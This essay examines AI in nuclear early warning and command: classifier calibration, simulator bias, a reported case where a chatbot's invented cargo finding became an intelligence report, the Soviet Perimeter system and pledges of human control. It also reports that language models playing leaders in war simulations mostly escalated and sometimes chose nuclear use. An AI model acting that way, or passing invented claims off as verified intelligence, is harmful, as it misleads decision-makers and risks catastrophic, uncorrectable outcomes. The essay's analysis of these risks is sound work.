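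Simulated attacks can fill the gap in training data, but they contain their makers' assumptions. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. If a simulator's makers shared that view, they would simulate mostly massive attacks, and a classifier trained on them might give a small attack a low score. Petrov could explain his reasoning to a superior who disagreed with it, but a low score doesn't show the crew any reasoning they could dispute.

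A simulator may also leave out the oddities of real equipment. On the Vela 6911 satellite, changing background light may have distorted the second pulse of the 1979 flash. A simulation based on the satellite's original design would have shown two clean pulses, and a classifier trained on it might have rejected a real explosion whose second pulse was distorted.

A worse problem arises if all the attacks in the training data come from a simulator and all the harmless events come from real sensors. The classifier may then learn to tell simulated data from real data. For example, if simulated signals lack the faint flicker of a real detector, it might learn to label any signal with the flicker as harmless. It would do extremely well in tests with more simulated attacks, but it would label a real attack as harmless because the signal would have the flicker.

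Good test results can also become out of date. The damage-mapping programs in the BRIGHT Challenge did much worse on disasters they had not been trained on. A warning classifier would face similar changes when another country introduced a new missile, a satellite aged or engineers replaced a sensor. Retraining might help, but the old test results wouldn't fully apply to the retrained program.

### What a score of 99% means

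Classifiers usually attach a score to each label, and an officer may read a score of 0.99 as a 99% chance of attack. That is correct only if the classifier is *calibrated*, which means that 99% of the events with that score are attacks. Even a classifier calibrated on its training data will give scores that are too high if attacks are much rarer in reality than they were in training.

Engineers often train on a balanced set, half attacks and half harmless events, because a classifier learns little from a set that contains almost no attacks. The correction for this follows from Bayes' rule:

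odds of attack = score / (1 − score) × (real odds before the alarm / odds in the training data)

With a balanced training set, the odds in the training data are one to one, so a score of 0.99 multiplies the real odds of an attack by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The display would show 99% whatever the chance of an attack was before the alarm. If that chance was one in a million that day, it is now about one in 10,000. In the crisis example, where the starting chance was one in 1,000, it is now about 9%.

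The correction is easy to calculate, but someone has to supply a starting probability that nobody can measure. It also assumes that the classifier's scores accurately reflect the strength of the evidence, and neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar data. Engineers would need hundreds of real events with the top score to tell whether a program is right 99.9% or only 99% of the time at that score, and they have none for attacks.

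An adversary might also mislead the classifier by changing what the sensor observes, altering the data on its way to the classifier or tampering with the examples it learns from. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different label. An officer who looked at the data behind a false label might therefore see nothing wrong.

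Dual phenomenology offers less protection if the same classifier interprets both sensors' data, because one flaw could make it mislabel both signals. Two separate classifiers could also fail together if their makers trained them on attacks generated by the same simulator.

### What a language model could add

A commander needs more than sensor data. Agahi points out that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Much of that context is in written messages, which a language model can search and summarise faster than a person can.

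The Norwegian rocket of 1995 shows how this could help. A program that read incoming notices and compared them with each new detection might have found Norway's launch announcement within seconds and shown it to the Russian radar crew. They could then have checked the date and launch area against the original announcement.

A recent case from conventional war supports the same argument. On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says investigators found two central failures: people had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and computer systems had not exchanged information. A program that found the note could have prevented the strike. Agahi presents the strike as an example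 of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The case shows that AI-assisted targeting can go ahead on bad information, but it is poor evidence that AI produced it.

Besides the risk of missing a document, there is a risk that a language model will invent information. It writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, based on its training and the material it has been given. The result can combine a sentence from a source, a reasonable inference and an invention in the same confident style, so the reader can't tell them apart from the wording alone.

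### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes such an error. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

According to the full article, which nuclear-news reposted, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

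The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error. One source said the "entirely false" report had "almost started a war".

This account rests on unnamed sources. Four of them described the plans to intercept the ship, two described the preparations to board, and two said aircraft were already flying. CNN published no documents and couldn't find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told Europa Press that the department was committed to rigorous verification, but declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026).

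The account is credible because four sources agree on the main events, though outsiders can't tell whether all four had direct knowledge. The claim about a war is weaker because it is one person's judgement of what might have followed a boarding that never took place. It is also unclear how the report was checked before the planned operation, and someone may have looked at it and missed the error.

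The analyst was in the best position to check the chatbot's answer, but research suggests that chatbot users often don't check. Defense One reports a Wharton business school study which found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. It also reports a Princeton study in which chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gave people false confidence. Neither study tested intelligence analysts, but several of CNN's sources said that young analysts are more likely to trust these tools uncritically, and some older officials said AI had increased the pressure to publish quickly.

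### How a report hides its origin

The second use of AI in the ship episode may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's answer is recognizable as one on an analyst's screen, but once it is in the standard format, readers will reasonably assume that a trained person has compared the sources and chosen each word with care.

On 3 June 1980, a NORAD minicomputer put false missile counts into an official message format. The counts were random and differed between command posts, which helped officers recognise the error. A language model's error may be harder to recognise, because it is likely to be a plausible sentence and everyone who receives the report will read the same one.

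Such an error could enter nuclear warning through intelligence. Bruce Blair described NORAD as needing two indications for a high-confidence assessment and counting strategic intelligence as one of them. If it still does, a false report that an enemy was preparing for war could provide one of the two.

The danger grows when one AI answer turns into several reports. Suppose a chatbot wrongly outputs that a country is moving warheads to its missile bases. One agency publishes the claim, a second repeats it in a regional summary, and a third uses its own chatbot, which finds both documents and cites them as two sources. A commander now has reports from three agencies that all rest on the first chatbot's error.

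If the three reports were independent and each multiplied the odds of an attack by 10, together they would multiply the odds by 1,000, raising the chance of an attack in the crisis example from 0.1% to 50%. But all three come from one answer, so together they should multiply the odds by at most 10, which raises the chance to at most about 1%. Analysts knew this problem, called circular reporting, long before AI. Language models make it harder to detect because they rephrase what they copy, so a search for identical wording may not reveal the common source.

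Agencies can make the same error even if they never read each other's reports. A former official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly lightly altered copies of commercial ones. Two agencies with differently named chatbots may therefore be using the same underlying model, which may misread a manifest the same way for both.

Press coverage of the ship story shows how copying can make a story look better confirmed than it is. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* and TechRadar's article both relied on CNN, so they add no independent evidence that the episode happened. TechRadar attributed "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different sources, though CNN had attributed both to the same one. TechRadar's headline also changed components of a weapons programme to nuclear arms on board. People can make these changes without AI, and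 a reader who counted articles would have overestimated how well the story was supported.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy for hidden origins is for reports to label the statements that came from a language model and link each one to the original observation. In the ship episode, readers who saw such a label on the cargo claim would have known to check the manifest first. If every original observation also had its own number, a program could count observations instead of reports and show that three reports were based on one chatbot answer.

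The labels would have to be specific. More than a million people use AI tools, so a note that AI helped will soon apply to most reports, and readers will ignore it. They need to know whether AI corrected the grammar or identified the cargo. Somebody also has to check the links, because language models can cite a document that doesn't support the claim or doesn't exist. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. There is also no published trial of source labels in a warning centre.

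The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold periodic, independent fail-safe reviews, which examine whether nuclear weapons and the systems around them are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. These new reviews would also cover where those systems use AI and what could go wrong as a result. The United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s, but no government has published the results of one that covers AI.

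Such a review could find a chatbot that nobody had noticed, or two sensors that depend on the same classifier. It would be less able to determine how often the classifier fails, because the reviewers would have no more real attacks to test it on than the engineers did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative itself warns that reviewers can no longer assume they can adequately test and validate the technology. Periodic reviews may also fall behind software that changes every few months.

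Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that an examination of AI must cover the conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence that feed the nuclear command system, as well as the system itself. It warns that AI anywhere in that chain may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. The ship episode supports this wider scope. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot had no connection with nuclear command, and a review limited to the warning computers would have missed it.

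Another proposal, from Erin Dumbacher's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, is to keep people in control of early warning itself, at least until engineers have solved the problems of invented output and deliberate deception. This would prevent a classifier from sending an alarm on its own. It would not have stopped the ship report, because a person asked the question, accepted the answer and sent it out. Other people stopped the operation, but only when they went back to the evidence.

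The best evidence of how safeguards work in practice is a GAO review of the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, which call for verification and continuous monitoring. GAO published the review on 14 October, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes it. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had at least begun to follow the guidelines, but four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions.

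Ten projects are too few to describe all 300, some were at an early stage, and the news report mentions no nuclear warning system among them. The survey measured whether officials followed the guidelines, not whether following them prevents errors. Still, it shows that a written safeguard may exist without the staff to apply it. Monitoring is especially important for a classifier, because it can become less accurate when conditions change, without any visible fault.

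When the data centre for the nuclear test ban introduced NET-VISA, it kept its existing program running so that analysts could check both programs' results against the original recordings. A warning centre could use the same safeguard by running a new classifier for several years without letting it raise or suppress an alarm, and recording every case where it disagreed with the crews.

Such a trial would measure how the classifier handles routine launches, satellites and sunlight. Crews could also test it on recordings of past false alarms, where these survive, and on realistic test data like the November 1979 scenario. The trial would still include no real attacks, so it could more easily justify letting the classifier flag an event than letting it dismiss one.

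## Should a machine's report ever trigger a nuclear response without human approval?

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closest to building a machine that could trigger a nuclear response without human approval. Its engineers designed a system called Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985 and was "partially automatic". Former Soviet officials disagree about how much it left to people.

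### How Perimeter works

Most of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build the system, and from two Americans, Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman. Blair described the system in The New York Times in 1993. The Independent reported the next day that other specialists found his account unlikely but possible.

In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman explained that Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond. They thought American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. A leader who received a warning could switch on Perimeter and pass the decision to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. The officers had to check that Perimeter was on, that they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders, and that seismic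 or other evidence showed nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, they had the authority to launch.

They would first fire command missiles from heavily protected silos. In flight, these would radio launch orders to whatever Soviet nuclear weapons had survived.

Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Yarynich and describes a more automatic sequence:

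1. A high official switches Perimeter on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they seem to have found one, the system tests its links to the war room of the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If a link still works and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumes that someone in authority is alive and shuts down.
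5. If the links are dead, it gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

In Hoffman's version the officers go through the checklist themselves, so they may be able to question the evidence, whereas in Thompson's the machine does the checking and gives the officers its conclusion.

### Was there a fully automatic version?

The strongest evidence for a fully automatic Soviet system is a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published it in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. Korobushin told them that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the system, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When they asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was switched off and would be activated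 only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it and it "was never realized". Akhromeyev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who later described the automatic system as real.

Surikov's account is more convincing, because an engineer has little reason to make up a story in which his own design was rejected. Hoffman and Thompson also report that the Soviet leadership considered full automation and turned it down, but both drew on Yarynich, so their reports are not independent of each other. Korobushin may have been describing only the last stage, in which missiles receive their orders by radio and nobody at the silos has to act. The interviewers wrote up both conversations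 from notes, so we can't rely on his exact wording to settle the question.

Perimeter's current condition is even less certain. In 2009 Yarynich told Thompson that Russia was continuously upgrading the system, but Yarynich didn't know whether the crew would now use a button, a key or something else. Pavel Podvig called Perimeter "just another cog in the machine". Blair was more worried, but according to Thompson he had no up-to-date information either. Since then, Russia could have changed the sensors, the rules or the crew's role without outsiders knowing.

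### Why it could make leaders more patient

Launch on warning appeals to leaders who fear they will be killed or cut off from their forces before they can order retaliation. Perimeter was meant to remove that fear. A leader who received an ambiguous alarm could switch it on and wait. If the alarm was false, no explosions would follow and the system would stand down. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" in Moscow.

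Perimeter could provide this restraint even if it was secret, but it could deter an American attack only if American leaders knew about it. Hoffman thinks the secrecy was a dangerous mistake. American leaders who had never heard of Perimeter could have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

It isn't clear that Perimeter restrained anyone. Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, described them as built mainly to launch before American warheads arrived. He said satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders wouldn't consider an attack confirmed until radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before. If he was right, Soviet practice included dual phenomenology, at least for long-range missiles.

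By his figures, the order took 13 seconds to reach the silos and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the missiles would launch less than three minutes before the first warheads landed. Surikov went further and said the Soviet Union preferred to strike first, because informed officials doubted that their missiles and communications would survive an attack. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov explained what Perimeter was for, but in Thompson's article neither gave an example of a leader who had waited because of it.

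### What the machine would have to get right

A leader who relies on Perimeter no longer has to judge a missile warning correctly. The outcome depends instead on the report of explosions and the test for lost contact.

A report of a nuclear explosion is easier to get right than a missile warning. The rising Moon or sunlight on a cloud can be mistaken for a missile, but neither produces a pressure wave or radioactivity. But an accident can produce some of these signs. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, about a year after Perimeter entered service, combined an explosion with a large release of radioactivity. It affected one site, so a system that required signs from several distant places should have ignored it. The number of places Perimeter requires is not public.

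False data could also enter the system after the sensors, as on 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip made the Pentagon's screens wrongly show that 220 missiles had already landed.

None of the conditions that Hoffman and Thompson describe shows who was responsible for an explosion. An accident with a Soviet bomb, a terrorist device or an attack by a third country could trigger the sensors, yet in Thompson's account the command missiles would direct the surviving weapons at the United States.

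The communications test has a similar weakness, because the lines to the leadership can fail for ordinary reasons, as SAC's did in 1961. A single accidental explosion near the General Staff's war room could also meet both conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the lines.

Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a false or misleading report of explosions is one in 1,000, and the chance that the lines are down is also one in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both happen at once is one in a million. If one in ten of these reports has a cause that also cuts the lines, the chance rises to about one in 10,000.

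The last safeguard is the crew. When Thompson asked what would happen if a series of accidents fooled the system, Yarynich answered that the people in the bunker "can" launch, and stressed that nothing forced them to. But they would be underground, out of contact with their commanders and facing apparent proof that their country had been destroyed. Yarynich said he couldn't say whether he would launch in that position. If such a crew launched nine times out of ten, it would reduce the risk in the example only from one in 10,000 to about one in 11,000.

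### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the defence website War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter nuclear attacks on Washington, according to a later article on the site. The political scientist Nathan Orlando discusses such arguments in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, which the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI summarises. Supporters of an AI dead hand point out that hypersonic missiles, and missiles fired from nearby, could cut the time for a decision to as little as three minutes. The main benefit they claim is that retaliation would be certain even if an attack destroyed part of the command system, so an enemy would gain nothing by aiming at the leadership.

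The United States has sought the same certainty of retaliation by relying on people. For three decades of the Cold War, it kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a crew that could order retaliation if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. It told the Soviet Union about the aircraft to deter an attack. The United States also had command missiles like the Soviet ones and sensors to detect nuclear explosions, but according to Thompson, it never linked them into an automatic system because it feared accidents.

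Specialists on nuclear command distinguish positive control, which ensures that weapons can be used when the proper authority orders it, from negative control, which prevents their use at any other time. A dead hand strengthens positive control, but each step it takes without a person removes a chance to stop a mistake. Another article in War on the Rocks concludes that when AI is used in warfare, the danger of losing control outweighs any bargaining advantage from a threat that leaves something to chance.

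A dead hand could also help an aggressor. The article that summarises Lowther and McGiffin describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. NATO might doubt that a Russian president would carry out the threat, but it would have more reason to believe the threat if a machine controlled the launch and no one could stop it.

Orlando himself opposes letting AI decide on a launch. He argues that human doubt, fear and caution have prevented disasters, and cites Petrov's decision in 1983. Petrov reported the alarm as false, and nobody knows whether the leadership would have ordered a launch if he had called it real. According to RTVI's summary, Orlando writes instead that Petrov did nothing and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the alarm.

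Orlando also cites experiments in which language models played leaders in simulated conflicts. Most of the models escalated, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they chose to use nuclear weapons. These results are a good reason not to let a language model choose the response. They are much weaker evidence against a system like Perimeter, which follows fixed rules and would do nothing in a neutral scenario. The danger with such a system is that a wrong report can satisfy its rules.

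He does accept his opponents' point that nobody can guarantee every country would obey a ban on AI launch decisions, and that an attacker who suspects retaliation is automatic will be less willing to attack. But that suspicion can't stop a launch that begins with a sensor fault or an accident.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the official statements.

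| Government | Document | Key wording | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022; reaffirmed May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy, which a president can change |
| United States | Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, worded as a statement of policy |
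| United States, Britain and France | Working paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Policy |
| United States and China | Biden-Xi meeting, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Non-binding joint statement |
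| China | White paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Policy |
| Russia | Report to a treaty conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Policy |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Policy |

Pakistan also supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The list has no entry for Israel or North Korea. North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, says they will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers their command and control system. This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or that officers would launch it on orders given in advance.

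Pakistan gave its view in response to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, which concerns military AI in general and doesn't bind member states. In its own response, Russia accepted that human control over weapons that use AI is an important constraint, but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it.

Governments have also avoided stronger wording. In an article for the Arms Control Association, retired US general Jack Shanahan points out that the original draft of a US political declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear decisions. The published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

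AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists Section 1638 and the Biden-Xi statement among the existing barriers to autonomous launch decisions, but warns that governments could change or ignore such laws. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because they can't inspect the software in a command centre.

### What the promises leave open

The Biden-Xi statement and India's pledge concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who orders a launch because of a program's false but high-confidence report of an attack would still have made a human decision. Section 1638's clause on human action applies later, when people carry out an order the president has already given.

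The American, British and French promise is broader because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, which could include assessing an alarm. But the governments haven't said which actions are critical or what a person must do in them. An operator who releases a classifier's result without being able to see the sensor data might count as involved.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by human control, or by terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop", which was written for weapons in general, a human operator must select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but doesn't have to approve it.

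Whether Perimeter has a human in the loop depends partly on how the term is defined. It does if a crew decides whether to launch. In Korobushin's version, a leader switches the system on and it can then launch without further human approval. A government could argue that the leader made the decision by switching it on, even though the leader couldn't have known what the sensors would later report.

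New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders are unlikely to want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway. The Soviet record mostly supports that view, since engineers designed automatic systems but, by most accounts, the high command rejected them. Leaders have much less reason to refuse software meant to give faster or clearer warning. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

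Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, wants governments to use AI to give leaders more time rather than to speed them up. He warns that, because of automation bias, human control of the final decision may not stop an AI error. He proposes that decision-makers always be able to check an AI conclusion against independent sources, and that warning systems still work when the AI is unavailable. The pledges above don't state either requirement.
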